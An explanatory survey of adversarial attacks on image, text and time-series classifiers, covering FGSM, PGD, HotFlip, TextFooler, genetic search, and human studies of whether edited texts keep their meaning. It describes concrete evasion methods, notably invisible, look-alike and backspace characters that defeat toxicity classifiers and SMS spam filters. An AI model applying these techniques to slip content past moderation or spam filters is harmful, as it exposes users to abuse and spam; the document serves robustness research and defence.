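# How adversarial attacks on text and time-series classifiers differ from attacks on image classifiers

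## What did research on image classifiers establish?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, even though the right answer has not changed. In the textbook case, an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and the model labels it a gibbon, though people still see a panda. Researchers first showed this for deep neural networks in 2013, using images, and most of the field's vocabulary, attack methods and evaluation measures come from work on images.

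Text and time-series classifiers also fail on altered inputs. But an attacker cannot change a word by one part in 255, as they can a pixel value, and a change that nobody would notice in a photograph can be obvious on a plotted line. It therefore remains an open question how much of the image research applies to these classifiers, and the answer depends on what that research assumed.

### The definition and the budget

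A classifier takes a list of numbers x and returns one label from a fixed set. In CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so x holds 3,072 numbers, here scaled to between 0 and 1. A network with parameters θ computes a score for every class, converts the scores into probabilities, and returns the most probable class. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. It is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y, so the loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1.

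Training adjusts θ to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to raise it. To do this, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL. For each of the 3,072 input numbers, this gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases. Backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients for training, also computes this one in a single pass.

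Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the standard formal definition. For an input x with correct label y, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ such that

argmax_c p(c | x + δ) ≠ y  and  ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

An adversarial example must make the classifier give a wrong answer, and its perturbation must stay within a budget ε. An Lp norm measures the perturbation's size from the change at each position. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number, so a budget of 8/255 lets every pixel value move by up to 8/255 at once. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. L0 counts the changed positions. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label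 will do.

### Does a small budget keep the label?

The definition uses the budget, a limit on the size of the change, as a proxy for what a person would see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) justified the budget by the precision of the data. Ordinary image files store 256 levels per colour value and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to a smaller change.

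The budgets in common use are larger, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 classes), so this argument doesn't strictly cover them. They rest instead on the everyday observation that people mostly see the same object in the altered pictures. A budget can be too large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey.

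Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested the assumption that attacked images keep their original label at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, which accepts images as well as text, labelled those 2,629. The team counted an image as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

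The panel was only three colleagues, and the images came from attacks on an unusually robust network. Earlier work had found that such images fool people more readily. Still, it seems fair to treat the assumption as a good approximation at this budget rather than a fact.

### How small changes add up

The easiest case to follow is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results: score = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. If every input may move by at most ε, the worst the attacker can do is move each one by the full ε in the direction that its weight makes harmful. The score then changes by

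ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

and no permitted perturbation can change it by more. Take 3,072 inputs, a mean absolute weight of 0.05 and ε = 8/255. The sum of the absolute weights is 153.6, and the score moves by about 4.8. Suppose the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function. An image with a score of 3, which means 95% confidence in the right class, drops to −1.8, or 14%.

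Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If every weight has magnitude 0.05 and each pixel moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift in the output is about 0.09. The adversarial perturbation does more damage because all 3,072 small changes shift the output in the same direction. With weights of a given size, the total shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the L-infinity size of the perturbation stays the same.

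### From one gradient step to many

A deep network has no fixed weight per pixel, but it does have a slope per pixel at any given image. Goodfellow and colleagues put the slopes where the weights had been and got the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The sign is enough because an L-infinity budget limits each pixel's change separately. Under an L2 budget, the best single step is proportional to the gradient. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25, and defended this large budget by arguing that each pixel is essentially ink or no ink. A maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

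They took this as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements that contradict this explanation as stated. Many networks are piecewise linear, and the path from an image to its FGSM version crossed more boundaries between linear pieces than a path in a random direction. The adding-up argument still holds in a weaker form, in which FGSM works as long as the slope at the starting point stays roughly accurate over the distance ε. Mądry and colleagues found that it often does when ε is small, and that good perturbations align less with the initial gradient as ε grows.

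The natural repair is to take smaller steps and look at the gradient again after each one. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this as the basic iterative method (BIM) in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016):

x₀ = x
xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is a step size well below ε, and Clip keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid colour range. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the version that Mądry and colleagues made standard, runs the same loop from a random starting point inside the budget. It increases the loss by performing gradient descent on the negative of the loss. An attacker can rerun PGD from several starting points and keep the result that is worst for the classifier.

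Mądry and colleagues compared attacks on a CIFAR-10 network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples with the correct labels. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images. When attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255, accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone won't do much better than PGD. The conjecture assumes that every pixel can change by any amount up to a fixed limit, so it doesn't directly apply to inputs that can't be changed in this way.

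Using more steps does not make an attack better for every purpose. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images and photographed the printouts with a phone, and many still fooled the classifier. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, a survey by Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), reports that the one-step images survived printing and photographing especially well.

### Searching for the smallest perturbation

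FGSM and PGD fix the budget and make the loss as large as they can. The attack of Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner turns the problem around: it fixes the wrong answer and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces it. As Xu and colleagues set it out, for a target label t the attacker minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′, t),  where f(x′, t) = max(0, maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ)

and Z(x′)ᵢ is the raw score of class i. The function f is the target's deficit. If "cat" scores 5 and the target "dog" scores 3, f is 2; once "dog" has caught up, f is zero and the only thing left to reduce is the distance. The constant c sets the exchange rate between the two terms, and the attacker tries a range of values to find the one that gives the nearest successful image. An earlier attack from 2013 had the same structure with the ordinary training loss in place of f, and that loss keeps pulling on the image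 after the label has already flipped. The result of a Carlini-Wagner attack is a distance per image, which is handy where nobody has agreed on a budget.

All of these are white-box attacks, which use the model's parameters and gradients. A black-box attacker sees at most the outputs. If the outputs include probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient by nudging each input number up and down and comparing the results. This takes two queries per number, or 6,144 for one full gradient on CIFAR-10. Alternatively, the attacker can train a substitute model on the target's outputs and attack the substitute, since the resulting examples may also fool the target.

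### How robust are the best image classifiers?

The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget causes an error. Evaluators cannot test every perturbation, so they run strong attacks and count the images still classified correctly. Salvatore and colleagues note that this gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower the figure. Most current figures come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them as two self-tuning forms of PGD, an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

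*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard. The best CIFAR-10 model has 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.6% clean accuracy. The best ImageNet model has 62.12% at 4/255 and 78.80% clean. Both come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which took networks that others had adversarially trained and inserted an operator that flattens small variations in their internal features. Such an operator also gives gradient attacks less to follow, which is a reason for some caution about the last percentage point or two of robust accuracy. However, a vision transformer in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar 74.97% on CIFAR-10 without this operator, with 95.76% clean accuracy, by adversarial training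 on a large stock of synthetic images.

About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images can still be misclassified after a change of at most 8/255 per colour value. Bunzel found that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, which may reflect waning interest as much as the difficulty of improving. The realistic limit on accuracy is also below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that humans classify about 90% of the attacked images correctly, and their projections for ever larger models and datasets level off near the same figure. Removing the invalid images raised their network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

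Five findings from this literature are worth testing on text and time series:

- Tiny changes suffice: an undefended CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues examined had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255.
- Attacks that take many small steps beat attacks that take a single large one.
- Adversarial examples transfer, in that an example made for one model often fools another with a different design or different training data.
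- Adversarial training helps but costs clean accuracy, on average 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in Bunzel's comparison with ordinary models of the same or a similar design.
- Many defences fail once the attacker adapts to them, as when Carlini and Wagner broke one that had held up against FGSM.

### Text and time series as inputs

A text model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often with tens of thousands of entries. Each token has a number that serves only as a label, so tokens 5,000 and 5,001 may be unrelated. The model therefore looks up a word embedding for each token, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that training has arranged so that words with similar uses tend to lie near each other. The network computes with the embeddings, so an attacker can calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to them.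 But the attacker can't simply follow this gradient, because the altered input must consist of actual words, and a small step away from the embedding of "good" almost always ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any word.

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as the voltage of a heartbeat or the power use of a house. The measurements are real numbers, so every formula above applies unchanged. However, many series in the standard test collections have only a few hundred values. With 150 inputs instead of 3,072, the linear score in the earlier example would move by 0.24 instead of 4.8. Time series also have no shared scale like the 256 levels of a colour value, so a budget is hard to interpret without knowing how the series was normalised. Lp norms compare values position by position, which suits pixels better than events that can come a little early or late. The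 series 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 5, 0 have the same spike one step apart, yet the L2 distance between them is about 7.1, while each is only 5 from a flat line of zeros.

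## How is a harmful edit to a text found when words cannot be changed slightly?

A small gradient step from a word's embedding almost never lands on the embedding of another word. The attacker can round the result to the nearest real word, but this may return the original text.

Suppose embeddings had two entries instead of several hundred. A word in the text has the embedding (1, 0), the gradient of the loss with respect to it is (0.5, −0.2), and the vocabulary contains only two other words, at (2, 1) and (0, −1). An FGSM step with ε = 0.1 moves the embedding to (1.1, −0.1). The nearest word is still the original, 0.14 away, while the other two are each 1.42 away. A larger ε doesn't help, because every point FGSM can reach is closer to the original word than to either alternative.

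In a real vocabulary, a long step may end nearest to a different word, but the attacker may not be able to use that word. Ordinary embeddings put words close together if they appear in the same kinds of sentence, as opposites such as "good" and "bad" often do. If the attacker replaces "good" with "bad" in a film review, the classifier should change its answer, so the result isn't an adversarial example.

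Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) also point out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that replacing every word in a sentence with a neighbour makes it read oddly, even if each replacement is reasonable on its own, whereas an image attack can shift all the pixels at once without anyone noticing. Most text attacks therefore make a few large changes instead of thousands of tiny ones that add up.

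### Goal, edits, constraints and search

The usual way to describe such an attack comes from *TextAttack* (2020), a software library. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, uses the same scheme of four parts:

- a goal, which defines success, for example any wrong label or one particular wrong label;
- a set of allowed edits, such as replacing a word with one of its eight nearest neighbours;
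- constraints, which rule out edited texts that differ too much from the original or read badly;
- a search method, which determines the order in which the attacker tries the edits.

The allowed edits and the constraints determine which texts the attacker may use. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) calls this set of texts the search space. The search method only affects how many of the successful texts in that space the attacker finds, and how quickly. A high success rate can therefore come from an effective search or from loose constraints, and published attacks usually differ in both.

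The simplest constraint is a limit on the number of changed words, which is the L0 norm applied to text. Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is a finer measure that counts the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Neither accounts for meaning. Changing "terrible" to "horrific" takes five edits and leaves a bad review bad, while changing "now funny" to "not funny" takes one edit and reverses the meaning.

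Attackers therefore add constraints on meaning. The most common is a minimum cosine similarity between the embeddings of the old and new word. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Attackers can also use another model to turn the original and edited sentences into vectors and compare them in the same way. To preserve grammar, many attacks require the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one, leave words like "the" and "to" unchanged, or use a language model to discard replacements that don't fit the surrounding words. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) describes one strict setting that requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between words, a score of at least 0.9 on BERTScore, which compares whole sentences, and no change in part of speech.

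These measures can rank the same attacks differently. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) compared attacks on BERT, a language model, trained to sort news items by topic. DeepWordBug, which misspells words, made smaller changes by edit distance, averaging 11.75 against 53.18 for TextFooler, which replaces words. But TextFooler's changes were smaller by sentence similarity, which was 0.84 against 0.78 for DeepWordBug. Text has no single accepted measure of edit size comparable to L-infinity for images.

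### Characters, words and whole sentences

An edit to characters might swap two letters, drop or add one, or put a space inside a word. Readers usually still recognise the word, but the classifier may not. If the misspelt word isn't in the model's vocabulary, the model splits it into unfamiliar pieces or replaces it with a general placeholder for unknown input. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Text Analysis and Generation* (2021) notes that a spelling checker can undo many of these edits.

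Replacing a word with another correctly spelt word gets past a spelling checker but can easily change the meaning. Attackers can also paraphrase a whole sentence, which allows more natural wording but takes longer. They can also insert new sentences, a method best known from attacks on reading-comprehension systems.

All of these edits are visible. The closest match to an imperceptible pixel change exploits the difference between the text on the screen and the codes the computer stores for it. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, gives the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" different numbers, although most fonts draw them alike. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) found that replacing letters with similar-looking characters substantially reduced the performance of neural language systems but affected people only mildly or not at all. Unicode also includes zero-width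 characters, which are invisible on the screen. *Fall of Giants* (2021) identified 24 that an attacker could use.

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, tested four kinds of hidden edit: invisible characters, look-alike characters, control codes that display letters in a different order from how they are stored, and extra letters followed by a backspace code. They allowed at most five of these edits per text. They chose the edits using differential evolution, a search method that repeatedly combines candidates and keeps the better ones, without needing gradients.

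In one of their examples, a toxicity classifier gave the sentence "You are a coward and a fool" a score of 96.8%. The attack added five letters, each followed by a backspace, which lowered the score to 8.2% without changing the displayed sentence. Look-alikes, reorderings and deletions reduced the performance of IBM's toxicity classifier by up to 75% across 250 toxic sentences.

They also attacked a classifier, based on a relative of BERT called RoBERTa, that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With five edits, up to 80.0% of attempts to produce a chosen label succeeded. About a third of the attempts would succeed with no edit, because one of the three target labels was always the correct one. When the attacker could see only the label and not the probabilities, the best rate was still 79.6%.

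Invisible characters had no effect on the IBM classifier, or on a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Boucher and colleagues think the tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, probably ignored these characters. Such an attack can therefore fail before the text reaches the neural network, which has no real parallel in an ordinary pixel attack. The limit on edits also works differently, because even a thousand invisible characters don't change how a text looks, while larger pixel changes make a photograph look worse.

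### How many texts are there to try?

For visible edits, the attacker has to choose which words to change and what to change them to. Take a sentence of 20 words with 10 acceptable substitutes for each word. Every position then has 11 options, counting the original word, so the number of possible texts is

11²⁰ ≈ 6.7 × 10²⁰

If each word in a 20-word sentence has ten possible substitutes, trying every combination at a million queries a second would take about 21 million years. Allowing at most four changed words reduces the number of combinations to about 50 million, which is still far too many to try for one sentence, and longer texts have even more. The attacker therefore needs a way to judge an edit without trying every combination that contains it.

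### HotFlip: estimating the effect of a replacement

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient for this purpose. Their attack doesn't move the embedding along the gradient. It considers only replacements that exist, and uses the gradient to estimate how much each of them would raise the loss:

estimated change in loss = (new embedding − old embedding) · gradient

In the example above, the old embedding is (1, 0) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). The candidate at (2, 1) differs from the old embedding by (1, 1), so its estimate is 1 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0.3. The candidate at (0, −1) differs by (−1, −1), so its estimate is −0.3. HotFlip therefore picks the word at (2, 1), which FGSM followed by rounding could never reach.

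Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the same estimate in terms of one-hot vectors. A one-hot vector has an entry for every symbol in the alphabet or vocabulary, with a 1 for the symbol in use and 0 everywhere else. Replacing symbol a with symbol b sets entry a to 0 and entry b to 1, so the estimated change is the gradient at entry b minus the gradient at entry a. This replacement is the "flip" in the name of their method, HotFlip. An insertion or deletion inside a word counts as a series of flips, because every later letter in the word shifts by one place.

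One forward pass and one backward pass through the network are enough to estimate how much every possible replacement at every position would raise the loss. This takes far less computation than testing each replacement, but the estimate is reliable only near the original word's embedding. It assumes that the loss keeps rising at its initial rate all the way to the new word's embedding, which may be far away.

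Suppose the loss on the straight line towards (2, 1) changes by 0.3t − 0.5t², where t is the fraction of the distance covered. A tenth of the way along, the estimate of 0.03 is close to the true change of 0.025. At the new word, where t is 1, the estimate is 0.3 but the true change is −0.2, so the replacement makes the classifier more confident in the right answer. PGD avoids this on images by taking small steps, but a text attacker can't stop partway between two words.

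The attacker can, however, recompute the gradient after each complete replacement. HotFlip does this with a beam search, which keeps the b most promising altered texts at every stage instead of only the best one. For r replacements, it needs roughly b × r forward passes and the same number of backward passes. With a beam of 10 and 20 replacements, that is about 200 of each. If the same search measured the true loss for every possible replacement at every stage, it would take about 2.8 million forward passes for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70.

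Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a network that reads text one character at a time. They had trained it on AG News, a collection of short news items on four topics: world, sport, business, and science and technology. With flips alone, the attack succeeded on 98.16% of the texts. In an experiment that also allowed insertions and deletions, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. Changing one letter, from "mood" to "mooP", switched the network's classification of an item about Soweto from "world" with 57% confidence to "science and technology" with 95%.

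Word replacements were much harder. On a sentiment classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original word and the same part of speech, and they excluded common function words and other forms of the same word. With one or two replacements, they could create adversarial examples for only 41 of the test sentences that the classifier had got right, or 2%. The search was the same as before, so the low figure reflects the strict constraints and the short edits more than the quality of the gradient estimate.

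### TextFooler: changing the most influential words first

HotFlip needs the model's gradients. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, attacked classifiers with a black-box method, TextFooler, which needs only the output probabilities. It starts by deleting each word in turn and measuring the effect:

influence of a word = probability of the correct label with the word − probability without it

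If a positive review scores 0.95, and deleting "wonderful" lowers the score to 0.60, the influence of "wonderful" is 0.35. If deleting "film" lowers it only to 0.94, the influence of "film" is 0.01. When the deletion changes the label, the formula also adds the increase in the new label's probability. TextFooler skips the function words and works through the rest from most to least influential.

For each word, TextFooler collects up to 50 neighbours whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with that word's embedding. A technique called counter-fitting has adjusted the embeddings so that near neighbours tend to be synonyms. TextFooler discards any candidate with a different part of speech and any that makes the sentence too different from the original, then tries the rest on the classifier. If any change the label, it chooses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original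 and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct label and moves on to the next word.

This is a greedy search: it makes the best available choice at each word and doesn't go back to revise it. It could miss two replacements that work only together. In return, the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text instead of exponentially. Jin and colleagues tested it on 1,000 texts from each of several datasets. The results for BERT were as follows:

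| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews, one sentence) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG News (topics) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake news detection | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

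For a 20-word review, which could have 10²⁰ possible versions, 166 queries were usually enough to find a harmful edit. Ranking the words made the attack much more effective. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy after the attack was 68.3% on MR instead of 11.5%, and 80.8% on AG News instead of 12.5%. Removing the similarity check on whole sentences had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy on MR to 6.2%.

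*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* later reported similar success rates for TextFooler on AG News: 79.0% for BERT and 84.5% for RoBERTa. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, BERT's drop in accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5% corresponds to a success rate of 87%. The exact rate depends on the trained model and the set-up, but TextFooler's success wasn't limited to one trained network.

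### Genetic search

A genetic algorithm works on many altered texts at once. Alzantot and colleagues chose one before TextFooler existed, partly because it also needs no gradients. Their attack starts with 60 copies of the original text and changes one word in each.

To change a word, the attack finds its eight nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings and drops any beyond a set distance. A language model then ranks the rest by how well they fit the context, and the attack keeps at most four. It tries each of these on the classifier and chooses the one that most increases the probability of the wrong label. Words with more neighbours within the set distance are more likely to be chosen for replacement.

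If one of the 60 texts already fools the classifier, the attack is finished. Otherwise, it keeps the text closest to success and produces 59 new ones. Each new text has two parents, chosen at random with higher odds for texts closer to success. At every position, the new text takes its word from either parent with equal probability, and the algorithm then changes one more word. Combining parents can bring useful replacements from different texts together. The attack fails if it has not succeeded after 20 rounds or if it has changed too many words, with a limit of 20% for film reviews.

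The target was an LSTM, a network that processes a text word by word, with 90% accuracy on IMDB film reviews. The genetic attack succeeded on 97% of 1,000 correctly classified reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Alzantot and colleagues also tried making the same single-word changes one after another, without a population of texts to combine. That succeeded on only 52% of the reviews and changed 19% of the words, so combining texts helped. The genetic attack succeeded 70% of the time on a classifier that compares two sentences, where the attacker could alter only one sentence of about nine words.

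They reported a time of 43.5 seconds per successful attack on a review, using one graphics card. Based on the settings, a run that used all 20 rounds would need roughly 5,000 to 6,000 queries, although many runs would stop earlier.

The published results can't be used to tell whether greedy search is better than genetic search within the same search space. TextFooler's results are better, with a 99.7% success rate on IMDB reviews against an LSTM and 5.1% of the words changed. But the two teams trained their own networks and used different constraints, and Alzantot and colleagues cut the reviews to 100 words.

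### What do the newest results add?

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) returns to genetic search with an attack called GAversary. The attack chooses replacements that suit the four words on either side of the gap, rather than neighbours of the old word. It sets no requirement on part of speech and no minimum similarity. The paper compares GAversary with the earlier attacks BAE, which uses BERT to suggest replacements, and A2T, which uses gradients to rank the words.

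On MR, GAversary reduced BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, while BAE reduced it to 36.5% and A2T to 59.8%. GAversary also needed more queries per text (133, compared with 63 for BAE and 18 for A2T) and changed 20.7% of the words, compared with 12% to 14% for the other two. It was much less effective on AG News, where it reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 73.2% and changed 12.3% of the words.

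Some of GAversary's advantage probably comes from its looser constraints. It sometimes replaced "the" with "per", and all three attacks replaced names with others that aren't equivalent, such as Melbourne with another Australian city. Singh and colleagues didn't compare it with TextFooler, which in 2019 reduced a BERT model's accuracy on AG News to 12.5%, using 357 queries and changing 22.0% of the words. It is therefore hard to see GAversary as a general advance in search. The classifiers are also old designs, and the results are weak evidence about larger language models used as classifiers.

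In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested three spam-filtering apps that people use. They sent spam messages from a newly registered SIM card to phones running the apps, and checked by hand whether the apps marked the messages as spam. The visible edits altered common spam words but left web addresses and phone numbers alone. Most changed at most one character per word. The table gives each app's accuracy on unaltered spam and on four kinds of altered spam.

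| App | Unaltered | Space inside a word | Replaced word | Invisible characters | Look-alike characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 89.6% | 47.3% | 72.5% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| SMS Shield | 78.5% | 51.4% | 68.6% | 45.2% | 42.7% |
| VeroSMS | 79.3% | 54.8% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 40.4% |

For all three apps, the hidden edits did more damage than the visible ones. Ordinary word replacement, which researchers have studied heavily, was among the least harmful. Salman and colleagues also checked whether the hidden edits survived delivery to an Android phone and an iPhone. Invisible and look-alike characters survived, but reordering codes, which had worked well for Boucher and colleagues, became corrupted while the sender was composing the message. They therefore aren't a practical threat over SMS.

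Salman and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on a large collection of text messages. Its accuracy was 99.0% on unaltered spam and stayed high after visible edits, at 94.1% with spaces inside words and 96.9% with inserted letters, but it fell to 41.3% with look-alike characters. A classifier that handles misspelt text well can therefore still fail on look-alikes.

Among spam classifiers downloaded from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, invisible characters reduced one RoBERTa model's score from 99.7% to 17.6%, but one DistilBERT model's score only from 97.7% to 91.3%. This difference fits Boucher and colleagues' tokenizer explanation, although two of the BERT models lost about 20 percentage points.

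Inserting letters into the spam raised the accuracy of one of the downloaded models from 78.3% to 89.0%. A search aimed at that model is unlikely to have chosen edits that help it, so the edits were probably not tailored to each classifier. If so, simple rules were enough to get more than half of the spam past all three apps, and an attacker who could query a filter repeatedly would probably do better.

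## Do the edited texts keep their meaning?

In the results above, an attack counts as successful if the classifier changes its answer and the altered text passes the attacker's automatic checks. Those checks don't guarantee that the correct answer stays the same. One film review said that the makers deliver "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's answer changed from positive to negative. Most readers would probably also call the edited review negative, so the attack counted as successful even though it exposed no error.

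The example comes from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* by Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), one of several teams that asked people to judge altered texts.

### Why this is mainly a problem for text

Two photographs that look alike almost always show the same object, so an image attack that makes only small changes to the pixels rarely changes the right answer. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Elephant in the Room* that the same can't be assumed of text, because adding a single "not" can reverse a sentence's sentiment.

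Altered images don't always keep their meaning either. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of the CIFAR-10 images produced by attacks on a very robust network. Other researchers have produced such images too, but they had to search for changes that people would notice. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a test in which 40 people labelled ordinary and altered MNIST digits. Some of the alterations changed the digit that people saw but not the model's prediction, and the models that best resisted ordinary attacks matched people's labels least often on these images. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports the same kind of failure in models with certified robustness, meaning a proof that no change within the budget can alter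 their prediction.

A word attack can change a text's meaning by accident, because it looks for the words that most influence the classifier, and in a review these are often the words that express the opinion. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, measured this for TextFooler on Yelp reviews, which are labelled positive or negative. Of the words TextFooler replaced, 73% were relatively more common in reviews with the correct label, compared with only 45% of the replacements. The replacements were also rare, with the median one occurring 19 times in the training data, compared with 4,240 times for the median original word. Some attacks may therefore succeed because the new words are unfamiliar to the classifier, rather than because the meaning changed.

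### Do people think the meaning is the same?

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as an attack that preserves meaning, grammar and the label that people would give. The evidence for such claims was often weak. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) lists the human checks in earlier papers on text attacks. Most had fewer than ten participants, and TextFooler's had two.

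Morris and colleagues took 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack and dataset and showed each one to ten paid workers. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement that the changes "preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70, both below the 4 that meant "agree". People tend to call two texts "similar" if they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed, so studies that use similarity ratings instead probably overstate how well attacks preserve meaning.

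The team then looked for settings that would produce edits people accept. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between the old and new word from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of at least 0.98 between the original and edited texts, and rejected any edit that a grammar checker flagged as introducing an error. They kept the same search method. The table shows the results for BERT. SNLI and MNLI are collections of sentence pairs, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from the other.

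| Dataset | Meaning score, original settings | Meaning score, strict settings | Success rate, original settings | Success rate, strict settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of the drop came from the limit on word similarity. Removing only that limit raised the success rate on MR from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the limit on whole-text similarity instead raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar check raised it to 11.6%.

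Some of the remaining successful attacks are plain errors by the model. BERT's prediction changed when "film" became "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", although the advice is the same.

Morris and colleagues also ran greedy and genetic search under identical constraints, settling a comparison the original papers had left open. On MR, genetic search succeeded slightly more often (95.0% against 91.1% under the original settings, and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones), but it needed over 40 times as many queries. TextFooler's higher published success rates therefore came from looser constraints, not from a better search.

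### How much does one bad replacement matter?

Hauser and colleagues asked workers about single replacements instead of whole texts. For each of four attacks, ten workers rated each of 100 replacements on a scale from 1 to 7, seeing only a short stretch of the surrounding text. For TextFooler, 24% of the replacements scored above 5 ("somewhat agree" that the meaning was preserved), compared with 13% for PWWS (which takes synonyms from a dictionary-like database), 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE. BERT-Attack and BAE use BERT to suggest words that fit the context, but such words can still change the meaning of the sentence.

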